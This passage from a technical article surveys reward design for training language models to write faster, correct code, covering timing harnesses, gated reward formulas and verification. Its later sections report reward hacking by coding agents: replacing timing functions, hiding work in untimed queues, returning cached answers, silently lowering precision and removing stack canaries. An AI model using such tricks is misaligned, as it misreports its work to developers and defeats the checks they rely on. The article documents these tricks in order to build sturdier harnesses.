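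The method does not cover some code. Lean does not define what happens when a program reads a file or contacts a server, so the study excluded functions with such effects. A developer could model a program as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it sends, and prove equality for that function. For programs with several threads, the developer would instead need to prove a statement about the orders in which their steps can run.

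Exact equality is also too strict for much floating-point code. The learner could instead prove that the two results are always close, but this is a new specification and may be too weak. If it allows an error of 0.01, a program can return 0 whenever the right answer is within 0.01 of 0.

### Do learners choose rewrites that are easy to prove?

There is some evidence that agents choose less efficient code that is easier to verify when speed does not count. Ye, Lou and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions, but only 201 when they had to use the original code. A reward for meeting the specification gives agents no reason to keep the more efficient algorithm.

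A speed reward removes the incentive to write slower code, since a rewrite counts as an improvement only if it runs faster than the reference. It can still favour small changes, as a solver-based reward can. Ye and colleagues point out that a fast rewrite may need an invariant that is hard to find. The median speedup of 1.117 could reflect this difficulty, or many of the functions may have had little room for improvement. Running the same agent with and without the proof requirement would help to separate these two causes, but they leave that experiment for future work.

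Proofs take much more writing than code. Tan reports that published verification projects often contain 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code. In Ye, Lou and colleagues' study, the strongest agent ended with a median of 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. It proved 87.3% of all specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories within the 90-minute limit. Agents settled on their code early and spent the remaining time on the proof, even when a different implementation might have been easier to verify.

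With a limited budget, an agent may therefore do better to make several small rewrites than to attempt a large one. Suppose four functions each take 10% of a program's time, and one shared data structure takes 50%. Making all four functions 1.5 times as fast gives the program a speedup of 1.15. Making the data structure three times as fast gives a speedup of 1.5, but the proof may involve every function that uses it, and the agent gets no reward if it runs out of time before finishing that proof.

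A developer can reduce the number of proofs needed by timing each candidate first and asking for a proof only if it is faster than the reference. Partial credit for unfinished proofs could help a learner attempt harder rewrites, as it did in Ma and colleagues' experiments. But credit for speed should depend on a complete proof, because if a program skips part of the work, the learner may be able to prove everything except that part.

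## How should running time be measured and combined with correctness?

A proof that two programs give the same results does not show which is faster, so even a harness with a perfect verifier has to measure speed and combine it with the correctness verdict. Doing either badly can leave a model with little useful training signal. When Chambon and colleagues at Meta added average running time to a correctness reward, a small model improved by only 0.6 percentage points at writing correct code that ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions. After they changed the tests, the timing and the reward formula, the model improved by 11.4 points.

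### How AlphaDev's harness timed programs

A three-number sort takes a few billionths of a second, so almost anything else the processor does can distort the measurement. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore built a benchmarking service on separate machines. For each program that needed a measured speed, it worked as follows:

1. It took 1,000 measurements, spread over ten machines during training.
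2. In each measurement, it ran the program on 10,000 random inputs and read the time from a counter of the processor's clock cycles.
3. It reported the fifth percentile, the value that only 5% of the measurements fall below.

The researchers chose a low percentile because they assumed most disturbances, such as another process interrupting the program, can only add time. If a program takes 100 microseconds and interruptions add 50 microseconds to 30% of the measurements, the average is 115 microseconds, but the fifth percentile is 100. If the machine gets busier and interruptions affect 60% of the measurements, the average rises to 130 and the fifth percentile stays at 100.

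This method does not protect against a disturbance that slows every run. It can also overrate a program that causes its own delays. A program that runs quickly in only one of ten measurements would be scored on that fast time, although its users would mostly experience slow runs.

After training, the researchers timed the final programs on 100 machines. For lists of up to three numbers, AlphaDev's routine scored 236,498 and the human one 246,040, making AlphaDev's 1.04 times as fast. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than 0.3% either side of these figures, so the difference is clear. Timing errors of 5% could easily have hidden it.

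### Program length instead of time

For sorts of a fixed length, AlphaDev's reward used the program's instruction count instead of its measured running time. To check this choice, Mankowitz and colleagues generated and timed correct programs of various lengths, then calculated the correlation between instruction count and running time. For sorts of exactly three to seven numbers, the correlations were between 0.98 and 1.00. For routines that accept lists of up to three, four or five numbers, they were 0.65, −0.02 and −0.68, so in the last case longer programs tended to be faster.

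The fixed-length sorts have no branches, so the processor executes every instruction on every run. A routine for lists of up to five numbers branches on the length of the list and skips the code for other lengths. A long program with separate code for each case may therefore execute fewer instructions than a short one that shares code between cases. Program length and measured time had a correlation of −0.68 for these routines, so a reward for short programs would often favour the slower of two candidates. The researchers used measured time instead.

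Even a near-perfect correlation between program length and running time over a range of lengths does not establish which of two similar programs is faster. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gives a simple C routine that recent compilers turn into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's three-number sort, yet it ran between 1.06 and 1.29 times as fast. On one AMD processor the ratio was 1.07 with clang and 1.25 with gcc, and on one Intel processor it was 1.18 with clang and 1.29 with gcc.

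The details of the benchmark affect these ratios too. Neri subtracted the time the benchmark spent reading its list of test cases, which was more than a quarter of the total in the run that gave 1.06. Without the subtraction, the ratio would have been 1.04. The benchmark also drew the 13 patterns of order and ties with equal probability, so more than half of its inputs contained equal numbers, whereas random 32-bit integers are almost never equal. This difference should matter little for code without branches, but a routine with branches could be fast on one set of inputs and slow on the other.

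Neri also gives sorts with 14 and 15 instructions, although the AlphaDev paper states that no program shorter than 17 exists. One uses a loop and the other looks up positions in a table, and AlphaDev's rules for fixed-length sorts allow neither. The exhaustive search described earlier therefore proves that 17 is the minimum only under those rules.

### The same code on different processors

Mankowitz and colleagues timed the sorting function in LLVM's C++ library before and after AlphaDev's routines became part of it. The table shows the change in running time for floating-point numbers, so a negative figure means faster sorting.

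| Length of list | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −71.12% | −59.21% | −78.60% |
| 16 | +2.06% | −3.81% | −9.73% |
| 1,024 | +0.46% | −2.61% | −2.02% |
| 262,144 | +1.22% | −1.55% | −0.80% |

The new routines were much faster for lists of five numbers on all three processors, but on the Intel processor they made the function slightly slower for most of the longer lists tested.

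The small speedups and slowdowns should both be interpreted with caution. The function returns immediately for a list of one number, but the same benchmark showed a 3.95% slowdown for 32-bit integers on the ARM processor, with a p-value of 0.000. The researchers attributed this to noise. A p-value accounts for random variation between runs but not for a systematic difference between two set-ups, so a 1% or 2% change may not come from the new code.

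A reward measured on one processor trains a learner to write code for that processor. A developer who needs code for several types of machine has to time candidates on all of them and decide how to combine the results. If the speedups are averaged, a larger gain on one machine can offset a slowdown on another. Using the lowest speedup as the reward prevents this.

### How timing errors reach the learner

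The 1.91 speedup on identical code mentioned earlier comes from PIE, a project that trained models on pairs of slow and fast programs. Chambon and colleagues cite this speedup as a warning about timing programs on small tests.

Much smaller errors can bias the result of a search that keeps the fastest candidate. Suppose all candidates are exactly as fast as the reference, and each measured speedup has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest measured speedup will be about 1.07 among eight candidates and about 1.16 among 1,000. Timing the winner again removes this bias, as long as the developer reports only the new measurement.

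Training can magnify the errors further. Suppose eight correct candidates are equally fast, but seven get a measured speedup of 1.00 and the eighth gets 1.02 by chance. The usual formula divides by the group's standard deviation, so the eighth candidate gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as if the eighth's measured speedup had been 3.

Partly for this reason, Chambon and colleagues subtract the group average but do not divide by the standard deviation. The lucky candidate's advantage is then about 0.02, while a candidate with a true speedup of 3 would get 1.75.

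### Adding speed to correctness

The simplest formula adds a score for correctness to a score for speed. Suppose one candidate is correct and has a speedup of 1.2, and another skips some work, passes 90% of the tests and has a speedup of 3. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed plus the speedup, the correct candidate gets 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 and the wrong one gets 0.9 + 3 = 3.9. If the two scores are multiplied instead, the wrong candidate still gets the higher reward, 2.7 compared with 1.2.

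A weight on correctness of more than 18 would reverse the order in this case. If the incorrect candidate failed only one test in 1,000, the weight would have to be more than 1,800. No fixed weight works for every combination of pass rate and speedup.

Mankowitz and colleagues used a weighted sum in AlphaDev-S, a version of AlphaDev that replaces reinforcement learning with random search. Its cost, which the search tries to lower, has the same form as STOKE's:

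cost = correctness error + α × program length

In the version that worked best, the correctness error was the square root of the number of misplaced items in the test outputs. The weight α ranged from 0.01 to 5, depending on the task. The complete test for five-number sorts has 541 sequences, or 2,705 items. If α is 5 and length is the number of instructions, removing an instruction lowers the objective by 5, while misplacing 24 items raises it by only 4.9. The shorter, wrong program would then score better than the correct one.

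This was tolerable in AlphaDev-S, as in STOKE, because the sum only guided the search. After the search, the researchers timed the correct programs AlphaDev-S had found and kept the fastest.

Afterburner, a system that trains a model to improve existing solutions, also adds together rewards for format, correctness and efficiency. According to Chambon and colleagues, its solutions became more efficient overall, but the share that were slower than every human reference rose from 0.33% to 7.33%. Adding the rewards together may not have caused this rise, since the model could have learned to solve problems it had previously failed, and some of those new solutions could be slow. A developer who looked only at average efficiency would miss the rise in very slow programs.

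### Three gated formulas

In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite assembly programs that gcc had already optimised at its highest standard setting. A candidate's reward is its speedup if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Their harness times each program by discarding three warm-up runs and averaging the next ten.

In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write GPU kernels. The reward is 1 plus the speedup, capped at 3, for a correct kernel and 0 for a wrong one. The cap limits the damage from a rare timing error, and the researchers say that models seldom achieve true speedups above 3 on these tasks. Their harness runs only one task at a time on each GPU because competing tasks would distort the timing.

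Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, use a logarithm. Their system, CUDAPERF, translates ordinary programs into CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU code. The main part of its reward is

- the base-2 logarithm of the speedup, kept between −0.5 and 4, if the program passes every test
- −2 × the fraction of tests failed, if the program compiles but fails some tests
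- −3, if the program does not compile.

The table applies each formula to four candidates, leaving out CUDAPERF's smaller terms.

| Candidate | Equal-weight sum | SuperCoder | Dr. Kernel | CUDAPERF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, speedup 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2.58 |
| Correct, speedup 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| Correct, speedup 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Passes 90% of tests, speedup 3 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

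CUDAPERF gives no credit for speed to a program that fails a test, but it can still score a failing program higher than a correct one. A program that passes 90% of the tests gets −0.2, while a correct program that takes twice as long as the original gets −0.5. Raising the reward for every correct program by 0.5 would almost fix this, although a further penalty for unstable running times could still push a slow, correct program below zero.

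CUDAPERF also adds a code-structure score to every candidate's reward, even when the candidate is incorrect, so a wrong program with a high structural score could outrank a correct one.

### How the formula changes the risks a learner takes

All four formulas rank correct programs by speed, at least up to the cap, but they differ in how much they reward risk. Suppose one way of writing a program always gives a speedup of 4, and another gives 16 half the time and 1 the other half. The second averages 8.5 under SuperCoder's formula, compared with 4 for the first. Both average 2 under CUDAPERF's formula, because the logarithm adds the same amount for each doubling of speed.

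The extra point for correctness in Liu and colleagues' formula makes a learner more cautious. A safe kernel with a speedup of 1 gets a reward of 2. A riskier kernel with a speedup of 2 gets 3 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so it must be correct more than two-thirds of the time to earn more on average. Without the extra point, just over half the time would be enough.

The researchers did see cautious behaviour, which they call "lazy optimization". During training, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference kept rising, but the share with a speedup of at least 1.2 levelled off after about 100 steps. One model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left the rest of the calculation to the existing library. The formula may contribute to this, but small changes are also easier to write. AutoTriton, which others had trained on correctness alone, shows the same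 pattern. On one set of tasks, it was at least as fast as the reference in 30.6% of cases but reached a speedup of 1.2 in only 9.2%.

Liu and colleagues respond by adding a reward based on profiling, which measures how much of the running time each part of a program takes. The added reward is meant to direct the model towards the slowest parts. A developer could also raise the threshold for credit, so that a speedup of 1.01 times earns nothing.

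### The cost of a gate

A gate makes rewards sparse because a program earns no reward until it passes every test. Requiring high speed as well makes successes rarer. Suppose a model writes 16 candidates for each problem and has the same chance of success on every problem. If 43.5% of candidates are correct, all 16 fail on about one problem in 9,000. If candidates must also be fast and only 7.7% meet both requirements, all 16 fail on 28% of problems, and the model learns nothing from those problems.

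A developer could reduce this problem by adapting the graded reward that Zhang, Yan and colleagues use. A wrong program could get 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes, and a correct program could get 1 plus its speedup. Speed would then count only for correct programs.

Wei and colleagues tried a reward of this general kind, with −1 for code that did not compile, partial credit for passing some tests, and 1 plus a multiple of the speedup for passing them all. The average speedup was 1.38, compared with 1.46 for the simple gate. The 95% interval for the simple gate runs from 1.34 to 1.58, which includes 1.38, so this is weak evidence that partial credit did harm. The untrained model already passed all the tests for 61.4% of programs, so there was little need for partial credit.

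With the simple gate, the share of programs that passed rose to 95.0%, and the average speedup rose from 1.10 to 1.46. The average counts a failed or slower program as 1, which is reasonable because a user could keep the original, but it also makes some timing noise look like a speedup. If every program were an exact copy of the original and the timing error had a standard deviation of 5%, the average would be about 1.02 instead of 1.

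A gate also can't protect properties that the tests don't check. Wei and colleagues examined how Claude Opus 4, without further training, made programs faster. One of its methods was to remove stack canaries, which are values a program checks to detect whether an error or an attack has overwritten its memory. Without them, the program gives the same output on ordinary inputs, so it passes the tests and may run faster, but it is less secure.

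### Meta's tests for speed

Chambon and colleagues studied the whole process from test inputs to training, using Python solutions to contest problems and starting with the 12,275 problems in DeepMind's CodeContests. The original tests for the problems in their final training set take 0.088 seconds on average, so timing noise of a few hundredths of a second can change which program appears faster.

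DMC-Optim is a new data set with separate tests for correctness and speed. A language model wrote ten input generators for each problem, and the researchers kept a generated test only if human solutions agreed on the output. This produced 430,215 new correctness tests and 352,740 speed tests with larger inputs. A program can run out of time on a speed test and still count as correct, but a wrong answer on any test makes it incorrect.

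After removing unreliable tests and problems, they had 2,723 problems. For timed rewards they used only the 1,302 on which correct human solutions differed enough in running time. If every sensible solution takes about the same time, a ranking by speed mostly reflects noise. A model trained on the problems they had left out had a 43.5% lower success rate on the top-30% criterion than one trained on the selected problems.

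### Isolated timing and human rankings

At first, the harness could run programs on the same machines that were training the model and generating its answers. Those jobs competed with the programs for the processor, so the measured rank of an unchanged program moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. A program faster than 70% of human solutions could appear faster than only 29%. The researchers tried to use these times to estimate what they would have measured on isolated machines, but their estimates were less accurate than guessing the average.

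They therefore moved the timing to a separate group of machines that isolates each run. The speed of this service still drifted, so they corrected for it with a linear formula:

corrected time = a × measured time + b

The correction raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96. Any candidate whose reward was more than 30 training steps old was also discarded, because the machines' speed might have changed since the measurement.

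The harness then ranks each candidate against correct human solutions. If a candidate is in the top 20% on one test, the top 30% on another and the top 40% on a third, its average rank is 30%. Repeating the measurements changed a candidate's average rank by about 3 percentage points, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

A program's rank among human solutions is easier to compare across problems than its speedup, since doubling the speed may be trivial on one problem and impossible on another. But most software has no collection of human solutions to rank against. Ranking also doesn't distinguish a program that is ten times faster than the best human solution from one that is 1% faster.

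A fixed time limit worked almost as well as the best ranking reward and needs no human solutions. When the reward required programs to finish the speed tests within 0.5 seconds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote correct code that ranked in the top 50% for speed in 29.4% of attempts, compared with 31.3% for the best ranking reward. A 2-second limit reduced this to 22.1%. Setting a separate limit for each test from human running times lowered correctness by roughly 17% to 27%.

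### Which reward worked best?

Training is expensive, so Chambon and colleagues first checked possible rewards on existing human solutions. They tested whether better solutions consistently received higher rewards, a property close to the first section's definition of validity. The more consistent a reward was, the better the models later trained with it tended to do on the top-30% criterion (rank correlation 0.79).

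The table shows results for the Qwen model after 10,000 training steps. Each figure is the share of attempts that were correct and met the speed criterion.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in top 50% | Correct and in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness only, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Higher for a lower average time, if correct | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
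| Pass or fail: correct and in top 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Three levels: wrong, correct, correct and in top 30% | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| −1 if wrong, 0 to 1 by rank if correct | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Sum of correctness and speed | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sum rewarded fast but wrong code, and correctness was about 10 points lower than with the gated rewards. With no reward for correctness, the model stopped writing correct programs.

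The pass-or-fail reward also beat the continuous one, which is more surprising because pass-or-fail treats a correct but slow program like a wrong one and ignores any gain beyond the top 30%. The researchers think that broad categories filter out timing noise. Another likely reason is that the continuous reward mostly rewards correctness. Moving from the top 50% to the top 30% adds only 0.2, while making a wrong program correct adds at least 1. Narrowing the reward range for correct programs to between 0.5 and 1 lowered the top-50% figure to 21.4%, which fits this explanation.

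The pass-or-fail reward also resembles the criterion in the last column, which could make it look better than it is, so the researchers evaluated the models under 60 speed criteria, including time limits. The model trained with the pass-or-fail reward was within one percentage point of the best on 52 of them.

Larger models also improved. Meta's 32-billion-parameter CWM rose from 30.7% to 50.4% on the top-50% criterion. Training it for correctness alone on the new tests gave 35.6%, so about a quarter of the gain came from better tests and the rest from rewarding speed. Repeated training runs suggest that a difference of about two points in a single run is enough to rule out chance.

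Correctness sometimes fell more than the paper's summary suggests. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.0% on correctness when trained for correctness on the new tests, but 55.7% when trained with the pass-or-fail speed reward. A speed reward with several levels kept correctness at 59.3% and still raised the top-50% figure from 28.7% to 37.6%. Developers who value correctness over a small additional gain in speed might prefer the reward with several levels.

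On LiveCodeBench, whose problems were not in the training set, CWM 32B's correctness fell from 56.4% to 53.9% overall and from 29.8% to 25.8% on the hardest problems. Its typical correct solution was faster than the correctness-only model's on 82.9% of the problems where the two differed. According to the paper, these tests are too short to reward efficient code, but that doesn't explain why the model solved fewer hard problems.

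### What the model learned to speed up

Chambon and colleagues compared two versions of CWM 32B, one after speed training and one trained only for correctness, using the best of 20 solutions from each. The speed-trained version was faster on 200 of the 224 problems where both succeeded and their times differed. Another language model classified the reason for 174 of these differences. The speed-trained version's advantage came from faster input and output in 47% of the classified cases, from small changes such as avoiding temporary copies in 34%, and from a better algorithm, mathematical shortcut or data structure in about 15%.

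The speed tests use large inputs, so reading them quickly saves time on those tests. The benefit to a user depends on how the program receives its data, which may already be in memory if the program is part of a larger application. The model also tended to remove wrappers and interfaces that slowed programs down, including some that another benchmark needed to run the code. A speed reward favors any change that saves time in the harness, so the timing workload should resemble the program's intended use.

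The fastest human solutions still beat the speed-trained model's on 67% of the problems where their running times differed. Based on the classifier's labels, humans more often won through better algorithms, but these labels are uncertain because the classifier identified the faster of two programs only 68% of the time.

### Can a fixed measure replace the clock?

A harness could avoid timing noise by counting the instructions a program executes, which usually gives nearly the same result on every run. Wei and colleagues report that earlier systems for training compilers often used instruction counts or code size. LLM-VeriOpt's speed reward similarly added up an estimated time for each instruction.

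These measures miss differences in how long an instruction takes, as in AlphaDev's long but fast solution to the Buttons problem. Memory access can matter even more. Suppose a program adds up a large table of 32-bit numbers stored row by row, on a processor that fetches memory in blocks of 64 bytes. If it reads along the rows, it uses all 16 numbers in each block before fetching the next. If it reads down the columns and the table is too large for the processor's fast memory, it may fetch a whole block for every number, moving 16 times as much data with the same number of instructions.

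A simulator can include memory delays by modelling the processor in detail, and it gives the same measurement every time. But detailed simulators are much slower than real processors, and they leave out or approximate some of the hardware. The resulting timing errors are systematic, so a learner could end up writing programs that are fast only in the simulator.

Mahmud and colleagues' structural score is a learned substitute for measured running time. They extract features such as how a program accesses memory and how often its threads wait for one another, then train a small neural network to give the faster program in a pair a higher score. The pairs come from the fastest and slowest quarters of the candidates for each task, so the network gets little training in ranking programs of similar speed. The training programs were also written before reinforcement learning began, so the scores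 may be less reliable for code the model writes later.

Hardware limits can show that a measured running time is impossible, although they cannot rank programs. Suppose a GPU kernel adds two arrays of 100 million 32-bit numbers. It has to read 800 megabytes and write 400. If the GPU can move two terabytes a second to and from its main memory, this takes at least 0.6 milliseconds. A measured time of 0.1 milliseconds means that the timing is wrong or the kernel has not done all the work.

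A developer could use such a limit to cap the speedup for each task separately, instead of using one cap for all tasks. But the limit has to be based on the least work the specification allows. If the arrays were small enough to stay in the GPU's faster internal memory, the kernel could finish in less time than this calculation allows and still be correct.

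## How do learners earn the reward without writing correct, faster code?

A learner can earn a reward for speed without writing faster code by passing the output check without doing the work, making the recorded time too short, or solving an easier problem than the one the developer set. These are all reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness at Nvidia that rejected 14.5% of coding agents' submissions for reward hacking. A gated reward offers no protection by itself, because it depends on the harness recording the correct verdict and time.

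### Why the best evidence comes from GPU kernels

KernelBench is the standard test of how well language models write GPU kernels. Each task gives the model a short program in PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, and asks for a faster replacement. The usual check runs both programs on five random inputs of one fixed size. It accepts the replacement if every number in the output satisfies

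|output − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

The tolerance allows for rounding differences, but a kernel that returns only zeros also passes if all the correct answers are smaller than 0.01. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found problems in about 40 of the tasks. Some tasks had very small outputs, some had outputs that barely changed between random inputs, and some had slow references that were easy to beat.

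The fixed input size hides other errors. Suppose a kernel processes numbers in blocks of 256 and ignores any incomplete block at the end. It handles 16,384 numbers correctly because they make exactly 64 blocks, but with 16,500 numbers it leaves out the last 116. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) gives such errors as one reason the usual checks overestimate correctness.

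GPU timings are also unusually easy to distort. The program controlling a GPU can queue work and carry on, so a harness that doesn't wait for the GPU to finish may stop the clock too early. If the candidate runs in the same process as the timing code, it can change that code. Finally, researchers have published thousands of generated kernels, so outsiders can rerun them and find the false speedups.

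### Output, clock and task

A program can defeat the output check by producing an acceptable answer without doing the calculation. It may store the answers to expected inputs, leave out a step whose effect the tests cannot detect, or reuse a correct answer left in memory. If the harness runs the reference first and then frees the memory that held the result, the candidate may get the same memory for its output. A kernel that writes nothing would then appear to return the right answer.

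Lin and colleagues saw agents get falsely short times in several ways. Some moved work to a queue that the timer did not cover, or replaced the timing functions with ones that returned shorter times. Others saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. A program could also return an object that delayed the calculation until the harness checked the answer, after timing had stopped. In one case, the first run computed the correct result and left it in memory, and the timed runs did nothing.

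A program can also pass a check it hasn't tampered with, in a correctly measured time, and still not do the task. It may call the library function it was supposed to replace, or calculate with 16-bit numbers when the task requires 32-bit ones and then convert the result back. A common 16-bit format rounds each number by at most about 0.05%, so a check with a 1% tolerance often won't detect the change. The problem also occurs outside kernels. Ye and colleagues cite a system whose apparent sixfold improvement came from regenerating the test values instead of storing them.

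The table shows what Lin and colleagues' harness rejected. The last row is the 589 rejected submissions minus those in the other rows, assuming each submission is counted under only one heading.

| What the program did | Submissions | Share of all submissions | What it corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated at lower precision | 259 | 6.4% | Task |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Clock |
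| Hid work in another queue | 100 | 2.5% | Clock |
| Returned a saved answer | 67 | 1.6% | Clock |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Mostly clock |

About half of the rejected submissions made the timer record too short a time, so a perfect correctness check would have accepted many of them. Lower precision is harder to judge because whether it counts as cheating depends on the specification. Lin and colleagues allow it when the input and output formats match and the result stays within a tight tolerance, because some problems do not need full 32-bit precision.

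The 14.5% covers only what the harness detected, so it leaves out unnoticed exploits and may include some legitimate programs. The agents used feedback from the harness to search for fast kernels but were not trained on the reward. Such training could make successful exploits more common.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case began on 20 February 2025, when the Japanese start-up Sakana AI published *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025), a report on a system that translates PyTorch programs into CUDA. Several language models propose kernels, a harness tests and times them, and the best correct ones go into the next prompt as examples. The system does not train the models, but the harness guides its search in the same way as a reward.

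The company announced speedups "as high as 10–100x" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2025), but the median speedup was 1.34 across all 250 tasks and 1.52 on the 186 where the system matched or beat PyTorch. The large figures came from a few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix, where the reported speedup was at least 50. A speedup that large could be real, because multiplying by a diagonal matrix only scales the rows of the other matrix, and a kernel that does just this can easily beat a reference that performs a full matrix multiplication. It would still reflect the inefficiency of the reference more than the skill of the system.

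Other speedups were false. A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the kernels and helped show that the system had found what Sakana called a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Lange and colleagues had tested their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for suspicious code before publication, but missed the exploit. They had also used the KernelBench tasks unchanged, although METR had already removed trivial and abnormal ones for its own study.

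Sakana's accounts of the extent of the exploitation differ slightly. The corrected report says the exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases". The company's public statement, reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, says "a number of cases" and adds that the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, strengthened the harness and promised a revision.

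In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, in which they ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13. When they removed the tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the cheating kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120, and a few values that large can double an average. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable, because the first gives medians and the second used different models and fewer tasks.

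The new harness, robust-kbench, varies the starting values and input sizes and measures time in more than one way. The best speedups on its tasks were about 2.5x, and some depended on input size. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed on sizes that the search had not used, while kernels for part of a larger network kept their advantage.

### What the 39.5% audit found

The 39.5% figure in the first section comes from *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, in which Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited kernels from the public training examples for Dr. Kernel, the model whose reward formula the previous section describes. These examples teach a model to write kernels before reinforcement learning starts, so the audit measures errors that a harness let into the training data, not what the model later learned to exploit.

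Shah and Shrestha started with 3,134 kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication and sums. They kept those with a recorded speedup, which they took as evidence that the original harness had accepted the kernel. They then removed kernels that they could not test or that failed because of their own software versions, which left 2,638. Of these, 1,043 (39.5%) had at least one of the following defects, none of which depends on how much numerical error a developer tolerates.

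| Defect | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Returns an ordinary number where the reference returns infinity or "not a number" | 868 |
| Gives different outputs when repeated on the same input | 126 |
| Does not run | 62 |
| Returns the same storage on every call, so a later call can overwrite an earlier answer | 25 |
| Causes a GPU error during the tests | 16 |

Some kernels have more than one defect. Excluding the first row leaves 229 kernels (8.7%), so the headline figure mostly reflects how kernels handle "not a number" (NaN), the floating-point value that marks an invalid result. An honest programmer can easily get this wrong. For example, a common neural network operation replaces negative numbers with 0, and a kernel might implement it by returning x if x is greater than 0 and 0 otherwise. NaN is not greater than 0, so this kernel returns 0 for NaN, while PyTorch returns NaN.

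Shah and Shrestha argue that this is a serious error because NaN is a sign to developers that training has gone wrong, and the kernel hides it. They also point out that each kernel is meant to replace a particular PyTorch program, so that program defines the right behaviour. Both arguments are reasonable if NaN is an allowed input. If the specification excludes it, the 868 kernels' handling of NaN is not an error, just as (lo+hi)/2 is correct when arrays are short enough.

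But the 8.7% figure leaves out every error that involves a tolerance, so it is not a good estimate of the overall error rate either. The full audit also tried very large and very small numbers, new input sizes and other number formats. Of the kernels each test applied to, 23.6% gave wrong values on varied inputs and 18.1% failed on a new size. In total, 62.1% failed at least one test, and 42.9% did when Shah and Shrestha dropped the NaN test. Some of these failures would not matter to a developer who needs only one input size and ordinary values.

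Some of the audit's verdicts were questionable. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 kernels that KernelBench's check accepted and their audit rejected. They judged that 16 were clearly broken and 8 had real errors whose importance depended on the tolerance. The other 7 were outside the audit's scope. The audit passed all seven kernels they wrote themselves, but they had used six of those to set the tolerances, so this is weak evidence that it rarely rejects good code.

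The audit's most useful result for reward design may be that a stricter tolerance catches few of the faulty kernels, since it cannot reveal errors on inputs that the harness never tries. KernelBench's original check accepted 1,487 kernels that failed the audit. A hardened version, which reduces the tolerance for 32-bit numbers from 0.01 to 0.0001, still accepted 1,263 of them.

The audit also covered 213 kernels from Sakana's archive that the company's harness had marked as correct. Of these, 43 (20.2%) failed a test, not counting failures related to number formats. Thirty-seven failed on a new input size, and only one gave wrong values on varied inputs of the original size. Most kernels in this sample therefore worked correctly on the narrow task they had been given. The sample contained simple operations that Shah and Shrestha did not choose for their speed, so it is weak evidence about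 the kernels with the largest claimed speedups.

### What the defences catch and what they wrongly reject

The simplest defence is to ban suspicious code. When Cognition trained Kevin, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes CUDA kernels, it gave no reward to answers that used PyTorch's own operations. It did this because some models had copied the PyTorch reference, or had written a broken kernel with an error handler that switched to PyTorch when the kernel failed. But such a ban also rejects a program that sensibly leaves one step to a well-tuned library and speeds up the rest.

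Correcting the harness can be less restrictive than a ban. CUDA-L1, a paper on another trained kernel writer, reports that 82 of the model's 250 programs had moved work to a queue that the clock ignored. Its corrected harness waits for all queues before stopping the clock, so programs can still make legitimate use of several queues. Lin and colleagues ban additional queues. They accept that this disadvantages some legitimate programs, because they expect the large calculations in their benchmark to gain little from more than one queue. Their harness also uses PyTorch's standard memory allocator, which can put other kernels at a disadvantage when a task needs more than half of the GPU's memory.

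The reward formula itself can limit what an exploit earns. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8)) for a correct kernel; otherwise 0

A correct kernel with a speedup of 1 earns a reward of about 0.55, one with a speedup of 3 earns 0.90, and one with a speedup of 100 earns almost 1. A false speedup of 100 therefore earns only slightly more than a true speedup of 3. But a program that calls the baseline would earn 0.55 if the harness accepted it. Tehrani and colleagues use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to check what code a program can reach, and a language model to look for other tricks. Training raised the share of correct kernels on the first attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%.

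More varied tests catch errors that bans cannot, but they may also reject correct kernels. The table compares three checks on kernels with known errors. The last two rows show results from a companion paper to Sarkar's, as Shah and Shrestha report them.

| Check | Wrong kernels caught | Correct kernels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Random sizes, formats and values | 9 of 9 | 0 of 15 |
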